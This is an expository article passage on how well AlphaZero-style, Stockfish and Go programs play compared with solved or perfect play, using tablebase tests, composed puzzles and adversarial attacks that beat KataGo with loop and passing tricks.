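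Boige and colleagues compared these agents with a simpler method that uses no tree search. For each position, it tries every legal move, rates the resulting positions with the current value network, and uses the best rating as the training target. A blunder later in the game therefore doesn't directly change the target. This method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero did with any search budget. However, when it chose moves by looking only one move ahead, it lost narrowly to the AlphaZero agent with 512 simulations, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

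Networks trained on correct labels still make mistakes. Clausen, Reichhuber and colleagues (2021), in *Improvements to Increase the Efficiency of the AlphaZero Algorithm*, trained networks on 800,000 Connect Four positions labelled by a solver. Without any search, the best network chose a correct move in 93.5% of new positions under the fastest-win standard. A network a quarter of its size scored about one percentage point lower.

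In another experiment, Clausen and colleagues let different search settings compete during self-play and kept adjusting the most successful ones. In a comparison over 1,000 matches, the resulting settings won more games than the alternatives but agreed less often with the solver. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from slower wins, which don't affect the result of a match. Still, this is a reason not to use match results to choose settings for an agent that is supposed to become an expert.

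Some agents come close to being champions. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) reports on an agent that learned without tree search but used it when playing. In tests involving a near-perfect search program, the agent won about 99% of the Connect Four games in which it moved first, while a champion would have won all of them.

### Awari before deep learning

Researchers found similar gaps in awari long before AlphaZero. The game has two rows of six pits, with four stones in each pit at the start. A player picks up all the stones from one of their own pits and drops them one by one into the pits that follow. If the last stone brings an opponent's pit to two or three stones, the player captures those stones. Whoever captures more than 24 of the 48 stones wins.

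In *Awari is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) calculated the best result from all 889 billion awari positions and showed that the game is a draw with perfect play. The calculation took 51 hours on a computer with 144 processors. They then used these results to check eight games between two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, from the 2000 Computer Olympiad.

Marvin and Softwari already had perfect databases for positions with up to 34 stones, so their games ended once 34 or fewer stones remained. Before that point, Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, although people had expected nearly perfect play. Some of the mistakes were in their prepared openings, as early as the third move. Romein and Bal estimated that either program would lose to their database by about 27 stones to 21.

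Marvin won the tournament by 4.5 points to 3.5, even though it was the less accurate player. It won the deciding game despite making 13 mistakes. Romein and Bal counted any move that gave up a stone as a mistake, even if it didn't change the result. According to their notes on the game, only three of the 13 turned a win into a draw, and each time Softwari later made a mistake that gave the win back.

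## How well do chess agents play across all kinds of positions?

Romein and Bal could check awari programs move by move because they had solved awari. Chess is unsolved, so in most positions nobody knows which moves are optimal. Near the end of the game, however, tablebases now store the exact value of every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Researchers have used them to test chess programs in this small part of the game.

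### Endings with three and four pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested the AlphaZero-style program Leela Chess Zero on nine types of endings. In three of them, a king and a queen, rook or pawn face a lone king. In the other six, each side has a king and one of those pieces. They left out endings with bishops and knights because at least one side has almost no winning positions in them.

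The test covered every position in each ending where the choice of move affects the result, counting mirror images as one position. Leela made one move in each, scored by the value-keeping standard. Every position had equal weight, however rarely it comes up in real games, so the test measures whether Leela is an expert.

They compared two networks from the same training run. The strong one had a self-play rating of 3,062, and the weak one, from early in training, had 1,717. Haque (2021), a master's thesis on the same experiments, gives the number of mistakes at four search budgets. The totals for the 20.6 million four-piece positions are:

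| Simulations per move | Weak network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 47,581 (0.23%) |
| 400 | 171,936 (0.83%) | 714 (0.0035%) |
| 800 | 115,659 (0.56%) | 249 (0.0012%) |
| 1,600 | 79,991 (0.39%) | 89 (0.0004%) |

The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak network did with 1,600 simulations. In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes in 54,031 positions, and searching with 400 simulations corrected all of them. With the same search, Leela also made no mistakes in the ending with a rook on each side, so by the value-keeping standard it was an expert in these four endings.

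In Nim, by contrast, Zhou and Riis's policy network chose correctly only about 40% of the time, even on the five-heap board. Leela had far more training and a much larger network, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the games.

Because of the fifty-move rule, a program that keeps a winning position on every move could still draw. Haque and colleagues leave the question of how often this would happen to future work.

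### Where the mistakes gather

Haque and colleagues measure how hard a position is by its decision depth. In a won position, this is the number of moves until checkmate, counting each player's moves separately, if the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. In a drawn position, it is the length of the longest loss that a wrong move could lead to.

Without search, the strong network erred more often in positions with rare decision depths, including some easy ones where checkmate was only a few moves away. In the queen against rook ending, for example, only 3.4% of the tested positions are draws. The network chose wrongly in 2% of these, compared with 0.15% of the winning positions.

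With 400 simulations, this pattern disappeared. A short search can follow a quick checkmate to the end, so it doesn't matter if the network has misjudged the position. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024), a talk on this work, reports that even a small search removed all the errors at decision depths below 35. The thesis, however, reports a few errors at shallow depths in two of the other endings.

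The results without search resemble those of Neumann and Gros, whose Connect Four networks were less accurate on rarer positions. The evidence from chess is less direct, because the number of positions at a given depth in a tablebase isn't the number Leela saw in training. Haque suggests counting the training positions as a next step.

### When search makes a right choice wrong

In a few positions, the network's first choice was correct and the search replaced it with a mistake. In one, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row.) Each side wants to get its pawn to the far end of the board, where it can become a queen. White wins by moving the pawn to d4, but only draws by moving the king to b3.

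The policy network gave the pawn move a slightly higher prior than the king move, 35.6% against 34.8%, but the value network gave a slightly higher value to the position after the king move, 0.146 against 0.105. Because the priors were almost equal, the value estimates determined which move got more visits, and the search selected the king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations.

The value network underrated the pawn move because the win depends on a trick many moves later. Both pawns become queens, White's first. White then gives three checks in a row. The last, on White's eighth move, attacks the black king along the first row, with the black queen behind it. The king has to step aside, and White takes the queen. The network rated the earlier positions in this line close to a draw, but rated those after the last check above 0.99. The search began to reach the positions after the last check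 at about 2,200 simulations, and from 2,700 onwards Leela played the pawn move.

Haque lists 19 four-piece positions, out of 20.6 million, where the network was right and all three searches were wrong. Such positions are very rare, but they show that a larger search isn't always better. In a more extreme five-piece example, Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then switched to drawing moves until it had run more than 80,000.

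### Five pieces and a comparison with Stockfish

That example comes from the ending with a king, queen and rook against a king and queen. Haque took a random 1% of its positions and tested the 830,716 where the choice of move mattered. The strong network made mistakes in 1.86% of them without search, 0.086% with 400 simulations and 0.028% with 1,600. The last rate amounts to about 230 mistakes in the sample, which suggests roughly 23,000 in the whole ending.

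Without search, the error rate was about eight times the four-piece average. With 1,600 simulations, it was more than 60 times the average, so search corrected a smaller share of the mistakes. But this is a single ending, and Haque chose it partly because it contains difficult positions, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the extra piece.

Leela did well in the position with the longest win, where checkmate takes 131 single moves with best play. It immediately chose one of the two winning moves. To win the game, it would have had to keep finding good moves for dozens of turns.

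Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela with Stockfish. Their five-piece endings had two white pieces and a king against a black pawn and a king, and they again sampled 1% of the positions. Adding up their counts gives these error rates without search:

| | Stockfish 15.1 | Leela 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven four-piece endings | 1.48% | 0.88% |
| Six five-piece endings | 1.63% | 1.69% |

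The hardest of these endings for both programs was a bishop and knight against a pawn. Leela made mistakes in 3.4% of the won positions and 3.6% of the drawn ones, while Stockfish made mistakes in 4.3% and 7.5%. Searching 400 positions greatly improved both programs on the four test sets Sadmine and colleagues tried, and Leela stayed ahead.

This comparison probably makes both programs look weaker than they are. Sadmine and colleagues set them to a rating of 2,850 to make them equally strong, while Zhou and Riis list the earlier Stockfish 14 at 3,555. In the ending with a queen on each side, Leela made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong network in the previous study. Stockfish also has no policy network, only a network that evaluates positions. It relies on searching far more positions than Leela does, so 400 is very few for it.

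Seven-piece tablebases would allow much harder tests, and researchers are building tablebases for eight pieces.

These results are good evidence that training a program to win games can make it nearly perfect in simple endings, including positions that rarely matter in its own games. They don't show how much of this accuracy came from generalisation. If Leela trained on about as many positions as AlphaZero, its training data could have included many of these 20.6 million. Leela can also use tablebases, and if its developers used them to correct the results of training games, some of its labels came from an oracle.

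### A Nim-like ending and a missed mate

Tablebases don't cover positions with more pieces, but some of these positions still have a known answer. A forced checkmate is the clearest case, because anyone can verify it by checking every reply.

Zhou and Riis built a pawn ending to imitate Nim. On the right side of the board, whoever moves first loses, so both players want to make the last move on the left. The pawns there act like heaps of three and two counters, from which a player may take one or two. White wins by advancing a pawn one square, which is like taking one counter from the heap of three, leaving two equal heaps.

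The match with Nim isn't exact. In the counter game, taking both counters from the heap of two would also win, because it leaves a heap of three. A pawn can advance two squares only on its first move, so the two players don't always have the same options.

As described earlier, Leela's search found the winning move almost at once because the value network already favoured it. We can't infer much from this about parity on a larger scale, because a chessboard has only eight columns and pawns therefore can't reproduce a Nim board with dozens of heaps.

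Leela's failure to find a mate in five after searching a million positions is more serious. It had also missed the mate in the original game against Stockfish 12. Zhou and Riis expect a conventional chess program to find such a mate almost instantly.

The reason is that the two kinds of program search differently. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which looks a certain number of moves ahead, then repeats the search one move deeper. It skips lines that can't affect the choice of move and examines unpromising moves less deeply at first, but these shortcuts matter less as the search gets deeper. Leela, however, may not reach the end of a line that leads to mate soon if its networks misjudge the first few positions along it.

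### Plaskett's puzzle

In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) compared the two approaches on a famous position that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. The grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, where it baffled several of the world's best players before the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it.

White appears to be losing but can force checkmate in 15 moves. The solution begins with two knight checks, followed by a bishop check that lets Black capture the knight. Later, White has to promote pawns to pieces weaker than a queen. An error in the original version let Black escape the mate, although White still won. Maharaj and colleagues therefore also used a corrected version.

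Stockfish 14 at first evaluated the original version as losing for White, and after 77 seconds the winning move wasn't among its top five. On the corrected version, it found the mate after about 24 minutes on an ordinary processor, having examined almost 1.9 billion positions. Maharaj and colleagues think the delay came from the bishop check. Giving up the knight looks bad, so Stockfish probably examined that line less deeply at first.

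Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the mate. The policy network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4% and a knight capture 15.8%. The search was much more one-sided than these probabilities, as 92.5% of its positions followed the capture and only 7.4% followed the winning move.

When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after examining 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela's networks therefore made the search much more efficient once the first move had been played.

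These figures suggest that Leela may have been fairly close to solving the whole puzzle. About 4.4 million of the 60 million positions it searched came after the winning move. If that share had stayed the same, it would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million positions in total. This is a rough estimate, because the share could have fallen as the search continued.

Leela needs far more computing than Stockfish to examine 60 million positions. In a 2021 computer tournament, on hardware the organisers considered fair, Stockfish examined about 1,100 positions for every one Leela examined. By this measure, Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

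The puzzle is a single position, and both programs have changed since 2021. There seems to be no published test of whether current versions of Leela would find this mate or the mate in five.

### A team of AlphaZero players

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AlphaZero on larger collections of hard positions. The Challenge set contains 15 puzzles that each take several correct moves to solve. The Penrose set, named after a position by the mathematician Roger Penrose, contains 53 positions. Many of these positions are fortresses, in which one side has far more material but can't break through the other's defence.

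With a million simulations per move, AlphaZero solved 11.8% of the Challenge set and 3.6% of the Penrose set, or about two puzzles in each. This was a quickly trained version, weaker than the published AlphaZero. In Penrose's original position, White can draw only by moving the king to a white square. AlphaZero gave every legal king move about the same probability. Its value network predicted a win, but its search predicted a loss.

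Zahavy and colleagues chose these positions because they are hard for programs, so the scores don't estimate how often AlphaZero goes wrong in general. The network could learn the answers, however, since it solved most of the puzzles after training on games that started from them.

The main experiment tested whether a varied group of players would solve more puzzles than one player. A single network represented ten players, and an extra input specified which one to imitate. One player received a reward only for winning, while the other nine also received a reward for putting their pieces on different squares from the most similar player in the group. Together, the ten played as many training games as a single AlphaZero would.

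Each player ran its own search on a puzzle, and a rule chose one player's answer by comparing how highly each rated its own move. With 100 million simulations, this team solved 9.2% more puzzles than its best single player on a set of 200 collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, and 1.7% more on a set from the website Lichess. It did no better on the Challenge set and slightly worse on the Penrose set.

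Between them, the ten players solved more puzzles than the rule did, because it often failed to pick a player with the correct answer. Trying different players also solved more puzzles than giving the best player several attempts, so the benefit came partly from the players' different styles.

In matches from 74 openings that each gave one side a large advantage, the team was also about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57%. For each opening, the team used the player with the best record in it. The rating does not show that AlphaZero had failed nearly every fortress it faced.

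### Finding mistakes without an oracle

All these tests need positions with known answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found a way to detect errors without them by giving Leela pairs of positions that must have the same value. If Leela rates the two positions very differently, at least one rating is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

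For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the position's value. Swapping the colours and turning the board round can't change it either. When there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board also makes no difference. The fourth check compares the value before and after Leela's recommended move. The two values should be similar if the move is good.

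Using searches of 400 positions, Fluri and colleagues found these differences on Leela's scale from −1 to 1:

| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.1 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

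The first check used randomly generated positions, and the other three used positions from a database of games. Large errors were rare in all four checks. Making the search eight times as large cut the number of failures by a factor of three to seven. A program that looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

One failure came from a game between master-level players. Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to zero, because White could force checkmate. Fluri and colleagues found this blunder without first knowing the right move. Many inconsistencies would matter less, since a program can misjudge a position and still choose a good move. The checks also miss any error that affects both positions equally.

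### Boards unlike the training data

Newer studies have tested transformers, the type of network used in language models, on unusual chess positions. For *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer to imitate Stockfish's choices in about 525 million positions from human games. The model used no search and didn't learn by self-play.

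They removed every training position that could arise only after a pawn had become another piece, such as those with three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up only 0.43% of the data. They then compared the network's moves with Stockfish's first choice:

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 100% | 56.3% |
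| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks against a king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network clearly learned how the pieces move, and this carried over to new boards. How well it chose among legal moves is harder to judge, because Stockfish can be wrong and a position may have many optimal moves. In the last row, White has at least two rooks and three knights against a lone king. Almost any sensible move should keep the win, so the 2% score doesn't show that the network would fail to win.

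Some of these boards also fall outside the definition of an expert, which covers only positions that legal play can reach from the standard start. Legal play can't reach the shuffled starting positions, but it can produce extra queens and same-coloured bishops, so an expert would have to play those positions correctly. The network receives only the current board as input, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. Mészáros and colleagues report that it often drew games this way.

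In complete games, the effect of shuffling the starting position depended on the opponent. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third out of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, the variant with shuffled starting positions. On Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1,550 and 1,571. Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces begin, but Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people, like the network, rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled start hurts both.

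General-purpose language models sometimes fail even to choose a legal move. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports tests on boards with randomly placed pieces. When the side to move was in check, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning chose an illegal move 21.9% of the time, and older models did worse.

### Do composed positions matter?

One could object that positions like Plaskett's puzzle never occur in games, so failing them doesn't make an agent any less of a champion. This follows from the definition of a champion. Zhou and Riis similarly find it unsurprising that Leela struggles with composed problems, because it was trained to win games from the standard starting position.

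But not all of Leela's failures involved composed positions. The mate in five came from one of its own games, and the bad rook move from a game between masters. These two failures prove that Leela isn't an expert, at least with the search budgets in those tests, but they don't prove that it isn't a champion. A champion may miss a win if chess is a draw with perfect play, and the masters' game may have passed through positions that Leela would never allow.

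Another problem with the objection is that the opponent also influences which positions come up. Zahavy and colleagues describe a 2008 game in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest chess program. Nakamura blocked the position and gave up material, and Rybka lost by playing too hard for a win. Rybka was a conventional program from long before AlphaZero, but the game shows that an opponent can steer towards the kind of blocked position that programs misjudge.

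Fixing these weaknesses may not be worthwhile for programs that mainly compete against each other. Crystal, a version of Stockfish designed for solving problems, has code to recognise fortresses and to avoid mistakes caused by skipping too many moves. These checks leave less time for ordinary positions, where most games are decided.

People who use chess programs for analysis have different needs, because they choose the positions themselves. Before the eighth game of the 2004 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik prepared an opening with a program that evaluated the resulting position as winning for him. He lost the game to Peter Leko, who had a decisive attack that a deeper analysis would have found.

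## What do the defeats of strong Go programs show?

Nakamura beat Rybka by steering the game towards positions that the program misjudged. In Go, researchers have trained programs to do the same. These programs lose to most amateurs but regularly beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, normally 19×19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores the points they occupy or surround. Because Black moves first, White gets some extra points, called komi.

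### Training an opponent against a fixed KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo's strongest well-tested version from mid-2022, which they kept fixed. The attacker started with random weights and had a much smaller network. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

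The attacker also searched differently. An ordinary search uses the program's own networks to predict both players' moves. Whenever the attacker's search reached a position where KataGo would move, it instead sampled a move from KataGo's policy network. Wang and colleagues therefore had to run KataGo's network on any position the search reached, which anyone with a copy of the program can do, but they didn't need to see its weights.

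An attacker that loses every game has little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues first trained theirs against weak, early versions of KataGo. They moved it on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the newest version, they gradually raised KataGo's search from one simulation per move to 131,072.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting, but under the computer rules in these games, such stones stay on the board. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it were far ahead. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for the areas that contained the scattered stones. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training used 0.13% as much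 computing power as KataGo's.

This is more than a technicality, because KataGo had trained under these rules and its network receives them as an input. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won only three, although its value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

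They repeated the training against this protected KataGo. The new attacker used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo had and played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. It found a different weakness, which also worked when they removed the protection:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
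| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used 600 simulations per move throughout. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with a few hundred. With ten million simulations, it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 50 games, but the attacker clearly still won more often than not.

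### The loop that KataGo misjudged

The attacker won by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that formed a loop. It first placed a few stones that looked doomed and let KataGo surround them. KataGo's surrounding stones joined into a loop, and the attacker then slowly surrounded the loop from outside.

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker began building the inner group on move 20 and the outer ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole group. In games like this, its estimate typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

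The loop itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the loop but altered the score by at most one point. The best moves and the fate of every group stayed the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a loop, this information can travel back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties several times and evaluate the group as safe. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis.

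More search helps with the easier cases. A strong Go player on the team chose ten positions where KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move. Even with a billion simulations, it chose a losing move in all five. These are blind spots like the ones in Nim, although here the correct answers come from a human expert rather than an oracle.

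### A novice that beats a superhuman program

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. One member of the team, a novice at Go, beat it playing both Black and White. In more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker's search assumed that its human opponents would move like KataGo, which may have hurt its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

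A single Elo rating for each player can't describe these results. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give figures that put the 2022 KataGo at about 5,120 points with 4,096 simulations per move. The highest human rating they list is 3,877. Under the Elo formula, that player should win about one game in 1,300 against KataGo. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at this setting but lost to beginners.

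The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the strong player on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, then the strongest on the server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the trick to beat several more programs, including FineArt, developed by the Chinese company Tencent.

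Pelrine even beat the server's bot after giving it nine handicap stones, so the bot started with nine black stones on the board. Wang and colleagues point out that a human professional with this advantage would win practically every game against any opponent.

### Losses with both colours

Wang and colleagues' main games began from an empty board, so we can use them to test whether KataGo is a champion. White's komi was 6.5 points, and the half point makes a draw impossible. Exactly one colour can therefore force a win from the start. Nobody knows which, but as with AlphaZero, a program that loses with both colours isn't a champion.

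KataGo is a different player at each search budget, so we need losses with both colours at the same budget. Without search, it lost to the passing trick as both Black and White. With 4,096 simulations per move, it lost 973 of 1,000 games. It is very unlikely that all these losses came with one colour, because the attacker played both sides and KataGo would have had to play that colour at least 973 times. Wang and colleagues also plot the attacker's win rate for each colour against KataGo with 8,192 simulations.

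With ten million simulations, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. If the players split the colours evenly, it lost at least 11 games with each colour. It therefore wasn't a champion at any of these settings, though for the longest searches this conclusion depends on how the colours were split.

Some other losses don't show that the losing program played badly. Tseng and colleagues' attackers also won as Black on 7×7 and 8×8 boards, playing fairly normal Go. The komi on these boards probably favours Black, since KataGo always wins as Black when it plays itself there. If White is lost from the start, even a perfect player would lose as White.

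KataGo's failure to be a champion on the full board isn't surprising. Wang and colleagues assumed that it must have weaknesses, because perfect play is out of reach. The loops also show that an opponent can reliably reach a weakness from the empty board. By contrast, a champion who moves first in Nim would never allow the blind spot at [1, 3, 5, 5, 9] to arise.

The same games are also strong evidence that KataGo isn't an expert. It had an easy win before the losing move and a lost position after it. This conclusion depends on human judgement of the positions, but the sequences are so short and the margins so large that an error in the analysis is unlikely.

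### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to protect a Go program. The first was to start a small share of its self-play games from positions with loops, which KataGo's developers had already begun doing. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo with a moderate search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the new version at 4,096 simulations.

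Tseng and colleagues continued this contest with later versions. They also tried their own defence, in which a version of KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network. The attackers again used 600 simulations per move:

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's simulations | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
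| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
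| After nine rounds | Loop, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| New network type | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a loop, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to recapture one. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had been dead. KataGo's network receives an input that marks forbidden moves, so it had the information it needed to avoid this. Giving up the two stones would have gained KataGo nothing even if the rules had allowed the recapture.

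In the nine-round defence, the protected program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final version beat every attacker it had met in training, although it lost about 3% of its games against the last one. Tseng and colleagues then trained the ninth attacker against this final version. They also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% as much computing power as the program it attacked. This second attacker's method mostly stopped working when that program searched more deeply.

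The third defence tested whether the weakness comes from the convolutional network KataGo normally uses, which analyses the board by combining information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails when a group is large. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. With a large search, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. It still misjudged loops, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation.

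This program also became more vulnerable as it became stronger. Tseng and colleagues played the original attacker against versions saved at different points in training, and the attacker tended to do better against the stronger ones. They saw the same trend in a small convolutional network trained for comparison. The ratings rose throughout and did not reflect the growing weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself may never learn to punish certain mistakes. Their experiment is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The new program had a different type of network but still learned by self-play, so the cause could also be something both types share.

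### Can more training remove the weakness?

Nearly all the reliable attacks use loops, so one could argue that Go programs have only a few serious weaknesses and that more training will remove them. Some evidence supports this. After KataGo's developers added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 version, the loop attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker, which had won 91% of its games, won none of 200.

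Defending against a known attack also takes little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the protected program took 282 days on a standard graphics processor, while training the attackers took 5,114. The protection weakened the program slightly, by about 107 Elo points relative to the original KataGo, but the final version was still far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully.

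Each defence worked mainly against the attacks used to build it. After the May 2024 version learned to resist the previous loop attack, Tseng and colleagues adapted an older attacker to it in 293 processor-days. The adapted attacker won 75% of its games at 4,096 simulations. Wang and colleagues had earlier estimated that reaching a 90% win rate against the May 2023 version would take roughly 10,000 processor-days. The two targets are different, so we can't compare these numbers exactly, but they give little sign that the computation needed for an attack was becoming prohibitive.

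Whether the weaknesses are "few" also depends on how we count them. To a human, the loop attacks are all the same, and a player can defeat them by capturing the inner group before the attacker captures the ring. The networks learned to handle particular loops from thousands of examples, but they did not learn this general rule, so changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it often made the attack work again.

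I therefore think it is possible but unproven that training can remove the weakness. The results show that it had not done so by May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them, so their experiments don't show whether the KataGo of 2025 or 2026 still misjudges loops.

### Stones that should make no difference

Another way to look for mistakes is to change a position without changing the right answer. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two meaningless stones to positions from games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself. They searched for additions that would make a program blunder. With two added stones, they could make KataGo, using 50 simulations per move, play a losing move in 58% of the games.

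Amateur players checked the examples and agreed that 90% of them led the program to an obviously inferior move. This human check matters because there is no perfect player to consult for positions like these. A larger search by KataGo can help confirm that the added stones don't affect the result, but it could make the same errors that the test is meant to find.

The 58% is the share of games in which a program looking for a mistake by KataGo produced one, not KataGo's error rate on ordinary positions or even on positions with random stones added. KataGo's search was also small. Wang and colleagues estimate that their version of KataGo became superhuman only above about 128 simulations, so a larger search might have corrected many of these errors.

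Wang and colleagues make a different objection. KataGo's network takes the last few moves as input as well as the board, so the added stones can make it look as if KataGo has just played a pointless move. An opponent in a real game can't force KataGo to play such a move, and anyone who could choose its moves would have much easier ways to win.

This is a good reason not to use the result as evidence about champions, but it matters less for experts, who must play well even after their own bad moves. Passing also makes a huge range of Go positions reachable. Black can place all the black stones in a diagram while White passes, and White can then place the white stones while Black passes. This works for any diagram in which every group has a liberty. Nobody would play this way, but the rules allow it, so an expert must be able to play well from the resulting positions.

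Wang and colleagues built one such position by hand. Black has several separate columns of stones and can win by joining them and capturing a large white group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect them immediately. KataGo lost 40% of the games it played as Black from this position against a copy of itself. A single missed reply loses the game, so even a small chance of error on each move adds up to a substantial chance of losing.

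### Shin Jin-seo's match with two extra stones

In July 2026, KataGo lost a three-game match to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (Cheon, 2026) reports that the second game was the first official win by a professional against KataGo.

The PC Gamer headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves out an important detail. Shin had a two-stone handicap, meaning he played Black and began every game with two stones on the board.

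The time limits also favoured Shin. According to the Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move in overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Its searches were therefore much shorter than those in Wang and colleagues' longest tests, which took more than an hour per move.

The handicap gave Shin a large lead before KataGo made a move. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts the lead at 18.5 points and Shin's chance of winning at 99%, while the Yangcheng Evening News puts the lead at about 17 points. Estimates like these normally come from Go programs, so KataGo would probably have rated its starting position as nearly lost.

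If that assessment is right, KataGo could have lost both games without making a mistake, because every move from a lost position is optimal. The defeats therefore don't count against it as a champion or an expert, and don't reveal a blind spot.

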